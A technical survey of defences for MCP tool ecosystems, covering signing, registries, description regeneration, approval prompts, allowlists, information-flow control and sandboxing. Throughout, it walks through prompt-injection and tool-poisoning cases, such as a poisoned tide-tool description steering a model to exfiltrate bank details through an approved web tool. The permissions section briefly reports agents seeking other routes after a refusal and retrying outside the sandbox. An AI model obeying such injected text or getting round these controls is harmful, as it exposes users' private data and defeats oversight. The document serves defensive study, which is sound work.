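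| Definition received | What the client does |
|---|---|
| A tool it hasn't seen before | Asks the user to approve it |
| A newer version | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| The same version with a different hash | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| An older version | Allows it, warns or blocks it, according to the client's policy |

Two of these responses are too lenient. A publisher isn't supposed to change a version after signing it, so the client should refuse an altered copy instead of asking the user. It should also block older versions by default, since an attacker could otherwise offer an old release with a known flaw and a valid signature.

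In their main example, Bhatt and colleagues describe an attacker who copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a document scanner, so users can't tell the copy from the original. Signatures would prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have the real publisher's private key. Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of impersonation "tool poisoning", so their claim that signatures counter tool poisoning doesn't extend to instructions hidden in a description. Somebody who publishes a poisoned tide tool under their own name can still sign it correctly, because a signature proves only who published the text and that nobody has altered it since.

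The same limit applies to rug pulls. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose publisher changes the server code to upload the user's financial documents, while keeping the old version number. If the publisher also keeps the signed definition, the signature and hash remain valid. An ETDI definition can include a hash of the tool's interface specification, which would reveal a new input or output but not a change in what the server does with the same inputs. A dishonest publisher could also leave the old hash in place.

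The client also needs a reliable source for the public key, which could come with the host or from a trusted directory. In a version of ETDI based on OAuth, a standard for granting access to online services, an identity provider vouches for the publisher and issues a token tied to a specific version of a tool. If the provider later learns of an attack, it can revoke the token for every user at once. Bhatt and colleagues built an implementation to show that the design is feasible. They argue that it is secure but report no tests against attackers. They also acknowledge that it would help little unless many publishers and hosts adopted it.

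Registries can check origin more simply by reserving namespaces. For example, a registry could accept names that begin with `example.org/` only from somebody who has shown that they control that domain. A stranger then couldn't publish a server as `example.org/tides`, but could still register a similar-looking domain.

A namespace is only as secure as the account or domain behind it. If a registry checked only who controls the account, anyone who claimed one of the abandoned GitHub names that Li and Gao found could publish an update. To prevent this, the registry would have to detect that the account had changed hands or require a signature from the original publisher's key.

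Knowing the publisher also helps after an attack. A few publishers uploaded most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub, so a registry can save its reviewers a lot of work by removing everything from a known attacker. But attackers can open new accounts, so this works best where accounts are hard to get.

### Does the description match the code?

Many honest tools have inaccurate or missing descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found that mismatches were common. Another 2,170 tools had no description. One likely reason is that the Python kit can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, and some developers may not realize that omitting the comment leaves the description empty. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a check that rejected every tool with a mismatch would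 reject many honest ones.

*TRUSTDESC* replaces the third party's description with one generated from the code, so the model never reads the original and there is no need to judge it. The process has three stages.

First, the program finds the function that handles calls to the tool and collects the code that this function can reach. A language model then removes the parts that can never run for that tool. One paper-search tool, for instance, used shared code that could filter results by year, but never passed it a year. A description based on all of the code might have listed a filter that didn't work.

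In the second stage, a language model describes the remaining code. An attacker could hide persuasive text there too, so the program first deletes all comments, shortens function and variable names to 20 characters, and removes promotional words from those names.

Finally, the program tests each claim in the draft that it can check. It turns the claim into a task, has an agent carry out the task with the tool, and removes the claim if it is false. In one case, a draft included the claim that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, and the program corrected the description. This stage executes the third party's code, so it should run in a sandbox.

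The researchers generated descriptions for 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1 percent of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7 percent with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. At most two tasks succeeded only with the originals, so replacing the publisher's text hardly reduced the tools' usefulness. With Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest commercial model tested, each description took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about eight times as much.

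The generated descriptions contained none of the malicious or misleading phrases from seven published attacks, one of which used a version of the arithmetic tool. The researchers inspected the new text but didn't rerun the attacks on an agent, though an instruction can't influence a model that never receives it.

The researchers also had a language model rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool sound more attractive. Agents chose the renamed tool over the original between 44.7 and 67.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers emphasize that the rate showed no upward trend, but the peak matters more because an attacker needs only one successful version. With 12 tools, however, some of the variation is probably chance.

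Input names remain a weak point. A call normally has to use the names the code accepts, so unless the host translates them, a name like the one in Kosman's last experiment could still prompt the model to supply a private key.

The method also assumes that the code isn't malicious, and leaves that check to malware scanners. An accurate description might mention that a mail tool secretly copies every message, but *TRUSTDESC* doesn't claim to detect such behaviour. The host must also pin the package so that it runs the same code that the program examined.

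The method's most serious limit is that it needs source code, and the current program handles only Python and TypeScript. Eight of the 20 servers originally sampled were dropped because they were remote or required paid accounts. The operator of a remote server could publish its source code, but users would have no proof that the server was running it.

### Who could run each check

Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide an MCP system into six layers: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registry with its supply chain. They name the earliest layer that could prevent an attack and a later one in case the first fails. Applying this approach to the four questions gives the following arrangement.

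| Question | Earliest useful place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text look malicious? | Registry, when somebody submits a tool | Host, whenever it receives a tool list |
| Has it changed? | Registry, for new versions of packages | Host, which knows what the user approved |
| Who published it? | Registry, which can verify accounts and domains | Client, which can check signatures |
| Does it match the code? | Registry, if it has the source code | Host, for local servers |

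Rostamzadeh and colleagues use a rug pull to show why checking at one layer isn't enough. The registry checks only the harmless version that the attacker submits, and the malicious behaviour appears later, when only the host can detect it. Servers that users connect directly also bypass the registry.

They mapped 13 existing defences against 49 kinds of attack. Nearly all of the defences address tool poisoning, but almost none address promotional or deceptive descriptions. There are also gaps at the host and in the supply chain, and protection is thin for the network connection. The mapping shows whether a defence is in a position to act against an attack, but not how well it does so. Cisco's scanner, for example, counts as covering tool poisoning even though its fixed rules caught less than a sixth of the attacks in the test described above.

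Shen and colleagues checked five open-source scanners and proxies (programs that relay and filter traffic between host and server) against their list of 38 threats, and found that each covered only two to four. A host's developers would have to combine several products for broader coverage, and some threats would still have no defence.

Cost is unlikely to stop a registry from generating its own descriptions. At $0.013 each, descriptions for the 19,200 tools in the study of mismatches would cost about $250, plus the work of running the tools safely. Spending more wouldn't help with remote servers, because only the operator can compare the description with the running code, and the operator may be dishonest.

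## Permissions for tools that have been loaded

Any check on a tool description can miss something, so some poisoned text will reach the model. The harm it causes depends on the agent's permissions, which are rules about which tool calls may go through. Software outside the model enforces these rules. The model can still propose a forbidden call, but the software blocks it before it reaches the tool.

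Suppose a user has connected three servers: the tide server, one that reads files, and one with a tool called `fetch_url`, which requests web pages. The user approved `fetch_url` long ago and uses it every day. The tide tool's poisoned description leads the model to read a file of bank details and then request a page on the attacker's website, with the details included in the address. The attacker copies them from the website's log. The file reader and `fetch_url` work as designed, and the tide tool never runs.

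| Permission | Who sets it | What the software checks | Does it stop the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call | The host's developer, then the user | The user's answer to a prompt | Only if the host asks and the user notices the address |
| Allowlist of tools | The user or an administrator | The tool's name | No, because `fetch_url` is on the list |
| Allowlist of arguments | The user or an administrator | The name and the inputs, such as the web domain | Yes, unless the attacker can collect data through a permitted site |
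| OAuth scopes | The user and the online service | What the access token permits | No, if the agent has legitimate access to the file |
| Limits based on what the agent has read | The host's developer or an administrator | The call and the session's history | Yes, if the rule treats the file as private and covers `fetch_url` |

### Approving each call

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page recommends, but does not require, that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before each call, so that the user can spot a data leak. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call under the default settings of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. Seven prompt the user, one decides based on the tool's annotations, and one leaves the decision to a language model. The other 32 have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished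 applications and all 16 developer kits.

A server can also request confirmation itself by sending a question that the host passes on to the user. This is called elicitation in MCP. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that do this by default before a destructive action, but 130 of them run even when the host can't pass the question on. Of these, 30 proceed without confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation input that the model can fill in.

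A confirmation input that the model can fill in itself gives little protection. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete a note, and the list of notes contained an injected instruction to delete a second one. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. When the server required `confirm=true` and the injected text didn't mention it, the models still supplied it and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. The instruction came from a tool's result, but the missing approval step would matter just as much if it came from a poisoned tool description.

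Yao and colleagues also paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7 percent of pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. The share fell to 47.5 percent when they added seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation. Both figures count every pair equally, regardless of how many people use the application, so they may not reflect the share of users at risk.

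Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare two approval rules for an agent that reads an email and sends a reply the user has approved. If the approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected instruction can use it to send private data, and the user's own reply then fails because the approval has been used. If the approval covers only the exact message, the private data is not sent. One narrow leak remains, since an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data happens to equal the approved reply.

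Dongol leaves tool poisoning out of the model. A poisoned description can influence the call that the host asks the user to approve, as in the example of the false relay address for outgoing mail. Approving exact arguments therefore helps only a user who reads them and knows what they should be.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of the product's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

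According to a post by Hyrax, human testers in an Anthropic test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, caught 89 percent, and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

Anthropic used these results to justify changing its own product, Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most of the prompts (Hightower, 2026). A catch rate also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and even the early rate is too low for a main defence.

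*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script does.

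Users refuse more often when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through single prompts. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor design. Still, a plan to read bank details to answer a question about tides would be easier to spot as suspicious than one long web address.

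Yao and colleagues estimated that if every application prompted for each tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4 percent of pairs would lack approval. But the user would also face a prompt in 82.6 percent of pairs involving harmless tools that the researchers' scanner had wrongly flagged as destructive, up from 32.5 percent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates users' fatigue from prompts and finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The simulation uses an assumed rate of fatigue, so it can't show which policy is best in practice.

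### Allowlists

An allowlist approves actions in advance so that the agent doesn't have to ask the user each time. An administrator may write one for a company, but users also add entries in passing as they work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action just once, or for a session or longer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices quietly widen what the agent may do.

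The user in the example approved `fetch_url` before connecting the tide server, and that approval still applies even though the risk has changed. A review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), identified this problem of permissions that don't fit a later context.

Restricting the arguments is much stronger. If `fetch_url` may contact only the national tide service and two news sites, the request to the attacker's website fails. A list of permitted recipients would likewise stop mail to the false relay address. These restrictions work even if the user doesn't recognize the attack and the model doesn't resist it. But if the list of permitted sites includes one where anyone can open an account and receive submissions, the attacker can collect the bank details there.

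Limits on amounts need to apply to the total across calls. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. An attacker could similarly steal a file by splitting it across many short web addresses, even if the length of each request were capped.

When an allowlist blocks an action, it must also block every other way to achieve the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. A model that can't reach a website through `fetch_url` may try a command-line tool instead. Narrow tools make the rules easier to write. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tool that runs one prepared database query rather than one that runs any query the model writes.

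Allowlists are practical for agents with a fixed job, such as a company's invoice agent that may need only five websites in a year. They are harder to maintain for a research assistant, which may need fifty in an afternoon.

### OAuth scopes

Remote servers often use OAuth. The user signs in to an online service and agrees to certain scopes, such as reading files or sending mail. The service issues a token that records those scopes, and the server sends the token with each request. The service, not the host, refuses any request outside the scopes.

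If the bank details are in an online drive, the file server's token lets the agent read them because the user wants the agent to read the drive. The service allows the request because it is genuine and the token is valid. The token's scopes specify what the agent may do for the user, but not why it is making a particular request. `fetch_url` then sends the details to the attacker's website without needing a token from the user.

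Permissions can still reduce the loss. A token limited to one folder would keep bank details stored elsewhere out of reach, and a token without write permission would stop a deletion triggered by injected instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI advises removing write access where an agent only reads, and using short-lived tokens. It also points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can limit a token to particular resources or tool inputs.

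MCP servers may vary their tool lists by authorization, so narrow scopes can also reduce the number of tools that a poisoned description could lead an agent to misuse. However, users who can't judge whether a launch command is safe may not be much better at judging a list of scopes, and they can't choose a narrower scope if a service offers only "full access".

### Limits that depend on what the agent has read

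The rules so far apply to each call regardless of what came before it. A host can instead withdraw some tools during a session. Dongol calls this a fence and gives an example similar to this one. An agent looks up the user's account number and then reads an email containing an instruction to request a web page with the number in its address. If the host withdraws the web tool when the agent opens the email, the model can still try to follow the instruction, but the request fails.

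The timing of the fence matters because an injected call can run before it takes effect. Dongol proves that a fence prevents any additional leak if, at the first untrusted read, the host permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model doesn't use secret data or the host's refusals to decide when to obey.

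This rule would be too restrictive if the host applied it strictly to poisoned descriptions. The model reads the tide server's untrusted description before the user has asked anything, so the host would have to withdraw `fetch_url` immediately, and the user could never have both tools in one conversation.

A more usable rule is for the host to block `fetch_url`, or ask the user about each request, once the agent has read private data such as the bank details. This stops the theft regardless of who wrote the instruction or where the model read it. It also interferes with legitimate tasks, such as comparing a bank statement with today's exchange rate at the user's request.

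Both rules break up a combination that the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The risk comes from the combination rather than from any single server, and users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session.

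A poisoned description introduces untrusted content as soon as the host loads the tool, so the host can control only the other two parts, access to private data and the ability to send data out. Only data theft requires all three parts. An agent that overwrites the user's SSH key does damage without sending any data out.

### Annotations

To apply such rules, a host needs information about which tools read, change or send data. MCP's annotations include four hints about a tool's behaviour.

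| Hint | What it means when true | Assumed value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

The values assumed for missing annotations are cautious, so a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But annotations are only the server's claims, so the specification treats them as untrusted by default. During the original discussion, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a hint it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project decided to call annotations hints and let each client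 decide how to treat them.

Few hosts act on the labels that describe a tool's behavior. Yao and colleagues found that labeling a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts they examined. Codex's command-line program skips its permission prompt for tools marked non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. Visual Studio Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. A false label could therefore switch off the prompt in either program.

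The bank details can be stolen without any false label. A tool that only requests web pages can be accurately labelled read-only, since it changes nothing on the user's machine or the website, but it can still send data out in the address it requests. A host that skips prompts for read-only tools would let the request through even if `fetch_url` also had an accurate open-world hint. Such a host should check both hints before skipping a prompt.

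Many tool developers leave annotations out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry and found at least one behavioural hint on 74.0 percent. But one publisher supplied 45.0 percent of the tools, all with the full set of hints, and without that publisher the share falls to 52.8 percent. Only 3.1 percent of all tools were annotated as destructive. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools in a different sample.

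The project's maintainers defend annotations as a shared vocabulary for describing risk. A company that runs its own servers can trust its own annotations and use them to decide when to ask employees for approval. A host can also combine annotations with other evidence, for example by blocking open-world tools after the agent has read private data. The maintainers accept that annotations can't guarantee anything, and they rely on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees.

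Their case is stronger than Spahr-Summers's question suggests, because a host can accept a server's label when it reports a risk and require better evidence when it reports that a tool is safe. In the example, the tools that do the damage also come from honest servers. Accurate labels on the file reader and `fetch_url` would let a host recognize the dangerous pair, regardless of how the tide server labeled itself.

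None of the four current hints marks private data, however. The March post lists five proposals for new annotations or related features, including `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI staff. In April, the Model Context Protocol project chartered an interest group to consider such proposals together. The group is also discussing whether annotations should change between calls or appear on a tool's results. Labels on results would be useful for a file reader, which may return a shopping list on one call and bank details on the next.

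More labels won't help unless hosts use them, so the maintainers ask what a client would do differently with each proposed label. They also ask whether the label would be useful only if it were true. If so, they would rather enforce the rule elsewhere.

### Tracking where data came from

A fence applies the same restrictions to everything in a session, so reading one private file can block every later web request. Three research designs track individual pieces of data instead. They were built mainly to defend against malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool results, and they differ in how much they rely on tool definitions.

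*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted material such as the text of an email. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check each call against a policy before making it. An email can affect the program's values or which branches run, but it can't add a new call.

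Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with teams in which one agent gives tasks to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of tests without CaMeL, averaged over five models, and in 0.2 percent when each agent used it. The remaining attacks worked because one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. An extended version of CaMeL that kept instructions and data separate between agents reduced the rate to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how much CaMeL helps that model.

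The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on ordinary tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points on a benchmark of industrial tasks, and 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted. The planning model reads them before writing its program, so the tide tool's description could lead it to include the file read and the web request, which the interpreter would then carry out. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act*, a poisoned backup tool similarly adds an email step to a plan for a bank transfer. CaMeL also needs more metadata than usual, because the planner must know the format of each tool's results in advance. A policy against sending private data to unapproved recipients could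 still stop the theft, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such policies.

FIDES, from Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how the labels combine. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both:

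{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}

FIDES treats a summary of two documents as untrusted if either document is untrusted. It normally keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing it under a variable name. A separate model can extract a limited answer from the text, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an instruction. Before a tool call, FIDES can require that untrusted material has not influenced a consequential action and that every recipient of the data is allowed to read it.

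On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped them all, but without attacks it completed only 41 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70 to 99 percent for the ordinary agent. A stronger model narrowed the gap. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1.

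Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted. A call prompted by a poisoned description would therefore pass the first rule, because FIDES would treat it as the product of trusted text. Relabelling third-party descriptions as untrusted would not fix this, because the model's output takes on the label of the tool list as well as that of the conversation. Every proposed action would become untrusted, and the first rule would block them all. The second rule does stop the theft, since the attacker isn't among the permitted readers of the bank details.

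ChainCaps makes that second idea its main rule. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool *t* combines values *x*₁ … *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the budget of the result is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the widest budget the tool's results may have. A value can lose permitted destinations as it moves from tool to tool but can't regain them. For example, if salaries may appear on the user's screen but not go out by email, the same limits apply to a summary that draws on salaries and public news. If somebody has marked the bank details for display only, the call to `fetch_url` fails even though the user has approved the tool.

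ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its servers, so neither needs changing. The proxy can't tell which part of the context influenced a call, so it assumes that all of it did. On 82 tasks with five models, attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 percent of runs without ChainCaps and in at most 4.8 percent with it. The agents still completed at least 96 percent of the harmless tasks. The proxy interfered with 45 percent of a harder set of harmless tasks, or 20 percent when it reset the budget between tasks.

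ChainCaps depends on separate manifests that list what each source may release and what each tool can do, so unlike CaMeL and FIDES, it doesn't need the planner to have read honest descriptions. If the user's company writes the manifests, the tide server's author can't loosen the rules by rewriting a description. But if the server's author supplies them, a malicious one can declare an overly wide budget, and Jiang and colleagues exclude that case from their claims. They also didn't test poisoned descriptions, so the protection against them is inferred from the design, not measured.

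Writing good manifests is also the hardest part of using ChainCaps. In one comparison, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, those written with a checklist blocked 90.9 percent, and naive ones blocked 27.3 percent. The naive manifests also let the agent finish only half of the harmless tasks. Even with good manifests, some attacks succeeded by writing a script to run later or by passing data between shell commands. The proxy can't inspect either of these because they happen below the level of tool calls.

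## Sandboxes for servers and plugins

The scripts and shell commands that escape ChainCaps still have to go through the operating system to access files or the network. A sandbox enforces its limits at that point, regardless of what the code does or what the model was told.

NSA guidance from May 2026 advises organizations to treat every tool execution through MCP as potentially high-risk. It recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying servers access to any files or internal networks they don't need. The guidance also quotes MCP's own documentation, which says the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", so hosts and users have to set up any sandbox themselves.

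### What has to be confined

A user might want to confine a single server or plugin, the shell where the agent runs commands, or the whole session, including the host program. A sandbox built for one of these may leave the others unconfined.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits the shell commands that Claude runs and any processes those commands start. Local MCP servers and hooks run outside it, with the full access of the user's account. Suppose the user has blocked access to a file of passwords and then connects a malicious tide server. The operating system blocks the model's shell commands from reading the file, but the server's startup code can still read it because Claude Code started the server outside the sandbox.

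Commands in Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox can normally write to the project folder, but they can't change the project's MCP configuration, hooks or skills. Otherwise, a command could add a server to the configuration, and Claude Code would later start that server without the sandbox's limits.

Claude Code's file-reading and web tools also run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules, so a user who blocks a file in the sandbox settings has to block it for the file-reading tool too. Conversely, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that a file write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell. They conclude that the access checks belong to individual tools rather than to the process as a whole.

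To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or in its sandbox runtime, a separate program that applies the same restrictions to any process. All the servers then share a sandbox, so if the mail server needs a key file, the tide server may be able to read it. Anthropic notes that the runtime can also wrap individual servers to keep them apart, and a cautious user could sandbox both the whole process and each server.

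### Plugins inside the host's process

A local MCP server is a separate process with its own memory, so the operating system can sandbox it by applying different limits to it than to the host. Without a sandbox, this separation gives little protection, because a server running under the user's account can still open the user's files.

A native OpenClaw plugin runs in OpenClaw's process, so the operating system can't tell whether the plugin or OpenClaw opened a file. Any operating-system limit strict enough to stop a malicious plugin would restrict OpenClaw equally.

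Permissions inside the process are weak because no memory boundary separates a plugin from the rest of the process. OpenClaw requires a setting named `allowConversationAccess` before a third-party plugin can use certain conversation hooks. This keeps a benign plugin from receiving more than the user intended, but a malicious one could look for the same text elsewhere in the process.

Other agents have similar extensions. Letta describes the "mods" for its coding agent as fully trusted code that runs inside the agent's process, and encourages users to have the agent write them. A mod can add tools, change permission policies and replace the connection to the model. Claude Code also has mods that run inside it, and any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox.

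Developers have a good reason for this design, since an extension that changes how the host works needs access to the host. The design suits code that the user or a colleague wrote. It gives a stranger's tide tool far more access than the tool needs, and the tool could run in a separate process instead.

Li, Huang and colleagues compare MCP servers to device drivers, because both add functions to an existing system. The comparison fits in-process plugins better. Many operating systems run drivers with the full authority of the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, so a bad driver can take over the machine.

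### Four ways to confine a process

Sandboxes differ in what they hide from a process and in how much software an attacker would have to defeat to get out.

| Mechanism | Files | Secrets in environment variables | Network | Child processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions, as in Claude Code | The user's real files, with rules; by default, most are readable and few are writable | Available unless the user lists them for removal | Only through a proxy that checks the domain | Have the same limits |
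| Container | A separate file system, plus any folders the user shares | Only those the user passes in | Usually open unless the user restricts it | Stay in the container |
| Virtual machine | A separate disk, plus any folders the user shares | Only those the user passes in | Through a virtual connection that the host computer controls | Stay in the virtual machine |
| WebAssembly | Only folders the runtime opens | Only those the runtime supplies | None unless the runtime provides it | None unless the runtime provides a way to start them |

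**Operating-system restrictions** limit what an ordinary process can do. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and the Linux program bubblewrap. These restrictions need little setup, and the process can still use the software already on the computer. But a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost every file on the computer, including files of passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them.

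A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Anthropic points out that a process with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys. A process with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox, for example by changing a program that the user later runs outside it.

**Containers** start with an empty view of the computer, and the user adds what the program needs. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains that containers share the host computer's Linux kernel, which keeps their processes apart. A flaw in that kernel could let a malicious server escape its container.

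**Virtual machines** each run their own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. They use more memory and take longer to start. Willison reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Cowork, its agent for office work. For the Claude.ai website, Anthropic uses gVisor, which puts an additional kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the real kernel.

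**WebAssembly** is a compact program format that runs inside a small runtime. By default, programs have no access to anything outside the runtime, which grants access to each file or connection separately. Microsoft's Wassette applies this to agents by loading tools as WebAssembly components. Unlike native plugins, these components can run inside the host's process without sharing its memory.

The main obstacle is that existing servers are mostly ordinary programs, which somebody would have to adapt. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system for observing how servers behave, which runs only compatible tools as WebAssembly. It gives them access to one data folder and selected environment variables, but no unsupervised network access. All other servers start as normal processes, and the paper recommends running those in Docker or bubblewrap if the user doesn't trust them.

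Published measurements of the overhead of sandboxing MCP servers are hard to find. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) measured the overhead of sandboxing a small program that controls a mobile-phone network. Running the program in a container took 65 percent more processing than running it directly, and running it in WebAssembly took 29 percent more. Memory use rose from 9.7 MB to about 28 MB in a container and 32 MB in WebAssembly.

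That program ran a continuous control loop, whereas an MCP server mostly waits for requests, so the processing figures probably overstate the overhead for a typical user. At the same rate, ten servers in containers would need less than 200 MB of extra memory. On a modern laptop, the work of writing the rules deters users more than the computing overhead does.

A sandbox also needs updates. In a blog post summarizing a comparison of five sandbox products, Vaughan (2026) reports that two had stayed on old versions of their underlying software for 399 days and at least 471 days. Their users would have remained exposed to any flaw that the software's developers had fixed in the meantime.

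### What current products confine by default

None of four widely used products clearly confines local MCP servers by default, according to documentation from the second half of 2026 (June for Codex).

| Product | What its sandbox covers | On by default? | Where local MCP servers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands | No | Outside the sandbox, with the user's full access |
| Codex | Commands that Codex runs | Yes | Not stated |
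| Visual Studio Code | Single local servers that the user selects | No | Outside a sandbox, unless the user turns it on |
| Docker Sandboxes | The agent | Yes | On the host computer, outside the sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on native Windows. On other systems, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, normally only after the user or a classifier approves. But a user's standing rule that allows, say, every `curl` command also approves the retry, so the command runs without the sandbox's limits or a prompt. A strict mode turns off these retries.

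**Codex.** OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the strongest defaults of the four for the agent's own commands, which have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Parts of the project folder, including Codex's own configuration, are read-only. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that these limits also apply to programs Codex runs, such as Git, but doesn't mention MCP servers. Until OpenAI clarifies this, users should assume the servers have full access.

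Some Codex plugins come with their own MCP servers. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* page, the plugin supplies the launch command, and the user's configuration can turn the server off or restrict its tools but can't set that command. A user therefore can't put such a server in a container by editing the command, as they could with a server they configured themselves.

**Visual Studio Code.** VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes the only one of these sandboxes designed for individual servers. On macOS and Linux, a user can turn on the sandbox for a local server and list the folders the server may write to, the files it may not read and the domains it may contact. The option exists only in VS Code's own configuration format, so it isn't available for servers defined in the `.mcp.json` file that Copilot reads directly.

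When the sandbox is on, VS Code automatically approves the server's tool calls because the server runs in a controlled environment. This is reasonable for a server that only processes local files, but it is a mistake for a mail server, because the sandbox has to let the server contact the mail service. If a poisoned description gives the model a false relay address, the message goes out through a permitted connection without a prompt showing the user the recipient.

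A project can also include its own sandbox settings, so someone who publishes a malicious project could leave the sandbox off, or turn it on with loose rules to avoid the prompts. According to the same reference, servers defined in a project inherit the user's trust in that project. The separate confirmation that Mindgard cited from Microsoft's documentation therefore seems to apply only to servers defined elsewhere.

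Docker Sandboxes isolates the agent and connects it to servers through a gateway. According to Docker's *MCP gateway* page, local servers run on the host computer. A server that the user registers as a plain command runs as an ordinary process, while one that comes as a container image runs in a normal Docker container, separate from the agent's sandbox.

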